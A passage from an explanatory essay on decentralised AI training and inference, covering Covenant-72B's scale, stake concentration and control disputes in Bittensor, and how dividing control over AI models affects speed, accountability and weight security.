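Orion-100B has the most parameters, and Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls it the largest such run over the open internet. But it used only 48 older Nvidia A100 chips, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. At the efficiency Cruz reports, those chips would need more than three years to match the calculations used to train Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B is therefore probably the larger run by total computation, the measure that matters most for capability.

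Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out in 2023. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, also compares it to models from 2023 or 2024. He reports that there were about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Anyone could join in principle, but a machine with eight of these chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is more than most people can afford.

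Pooled training runs would have to become much larger to compete with those of the largest companies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the biggest pooled runs used about 1,000 times less computing power than the biggest centralised ones. Pooled runs were growing about 20-fold a year and centralised ones fivefold, so the gap would close in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to assemble enough chips. Prime Intellect, which organised INTELLECT-1, trained its later INTELLECT-3 centrally.

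Even so, slower growth could produce open models that no single company has to pay for, which would matter if the current publishers of open weights stopped releasing them. It could also weaken regulation that relies on finding large data centres and ordering their operators to stop. About 160 of Nvidia's most advanced chips did most of the computing for Covenant-72B, so for now it seems too pessimistic to conclude that governing AI computing would require unrealistic control over computers in general. Ansari discusses this sceptical view, which holds that AI computing is "just distributed computing".

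### Who can change or stop a pooled run

Participants in the training of Covenant-72B could leave at any time. The developers extended part of the training because fewer participants took part than their original schedule required. If enough participants had left, the run would have stopped. Cloudflare could also have interrupted it by closing the storage accounts, although the participants might have moved elsewhere.

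None of this gave participants much influence over the model itself. Covenant AI chose the model's design and training data and adjusted its settings during training, while the validator decided whose work counted. Nous Research, the company behind Consilience, also decides what its network does next. It announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the network would train several new models and concentrate on performance. A participant who disagrees can withdraw a computer or start a separate project, but does not necessarily get a vote.

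Networks can also pool computers for inference. Petals, a research project launched in 2022, divides a large model's layers among volunteers. A request passes from one volunteer's machine to the next until every layer has processed it, so people can use a model that is too large for any of their own computers. No company has to run the servers, but a request can finish only if somebody is hosting every layer. A dishonest volunteer could alter the results, and might be able to reconstruct a user's text from the numbers passing through their machine. Such a network is hard to shut down or audit, and it can offer users less privacy than running a small model at home.

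### Bittensor

Bittensor advertises itself as a decentralised network for AI. It consists of markets, called subnets, which pay participants in a cryptocurrency called TAO for work such as training models or answering prompts. Other participants, called validators, score the work. A validator's influence depends on its stake, meaning the TAO that it and its supporters have committed.

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) used about 6.7 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025 to measure who held influence in all 64 active subnets. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could form a majority. Fewer than ten wallets could therefore control a subnet of 1,000.

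Rewards followed wealth, measured by stake, more closely than performance. Among validators, reward had a correlation of about 0.80 to 0.95 with stake and about 0.50 with performance. Among the people doing the AI work, the correlation between reward and performance was only 0.10 to 0.30.

Wallets don't correspond exactly to people. One person may own several, which would make control more concentrated than it looks, while a validator's wallet may represent many supporters. Lui and Sun suggest capping the stake that counts for each wallet, but a rich owner could get around the cap by splitting their stake among many wallets. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. Their data ends the day before Bittensor changed its economic system.

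As of April 2026, the network's upgrades went through a multisig held by even fewer people, three in all, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). That month, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled all three holders and had punished Covenant, partly by suspending its payments.

Steeves denied that he could suspend payments. He said he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant AI's subnets, as any other owner could, and had only temporarily stopped Dare from deleting criticism. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reported that he did not answer the allegation about the multisig. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* reported that by 13 April, four days after Dare's announcement, Covenant AI's former subnet was running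 a new training system that Steeves had designed.

Dare's claim that one man controlled the network remains unproved. But even by the official account, three people controlled upgrades and a small minority of wallets held most of the voting power, so control of Bittensor was much more concentrated than its computers were. The dispute damaged the partnership more than it damaged Covenant-72B, because Covenant AI had published the model's weights under an open licence and neither side could take them back.

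The same weakness could affect attempts to decentralise auditing. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting a model's reasoning into pieces and having programs, other AI models and human experts vote on each one, giving more weight to voters who have staked more money. The paper proves that, under the assumptions of its mathematical model, the result stays correct with up to 30% hostile participation. If the stake were as concentrated as Bittensor's, a few rich voters might exceed that limit. The system's judgements were 72.4% accurate in tests, so honest mistakes would also remain common.

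### Delay, blame and extra copies

Dividing control can slow an organisation down. An army may need a repair during a battle, and a company that waits for four outside approvals may lose customers to one that doesn't. Key holders can reduce the delay by agreeing in advance on kinds of change that need fewer approvals. Two of them might approve an urgent security repair, and the old version would return after a week unless two more agreed. Someone could still disguise a harmful change as a repair, so the holders would need staff who can examine the code quickly.

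People may also act less responsibly when they share a decision. Each of five holders may approve a change because they assume another has checked it, and they may all refuse the blame afterwards. Flock's camera network already has this problem. A public record of who approved each change would help. A multisig can provide one because every holder signs separately, whereas recombining a shared secret does not alone show who supplied the pieces. Each holder could also have a specific duty, such as checking the training data, and face penalties for neglecting it.

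Giving several organisations copies of a model can make it easier to steal. If one organisation has a 2% chance of having the weights stolen, the chance that at least one of five equally secure organisations loses its copy is about 9.6%. But most benefits of shared access don't require sharing the weights. A legislature or a rival company could use the model on the developer's servers, leaving only one copy to protect. The developer could then cut off a critic when it most needs access, so this arrangement needs its own threshold, under which the developer cannot withdraw anyone's access unless several other key holders agree.
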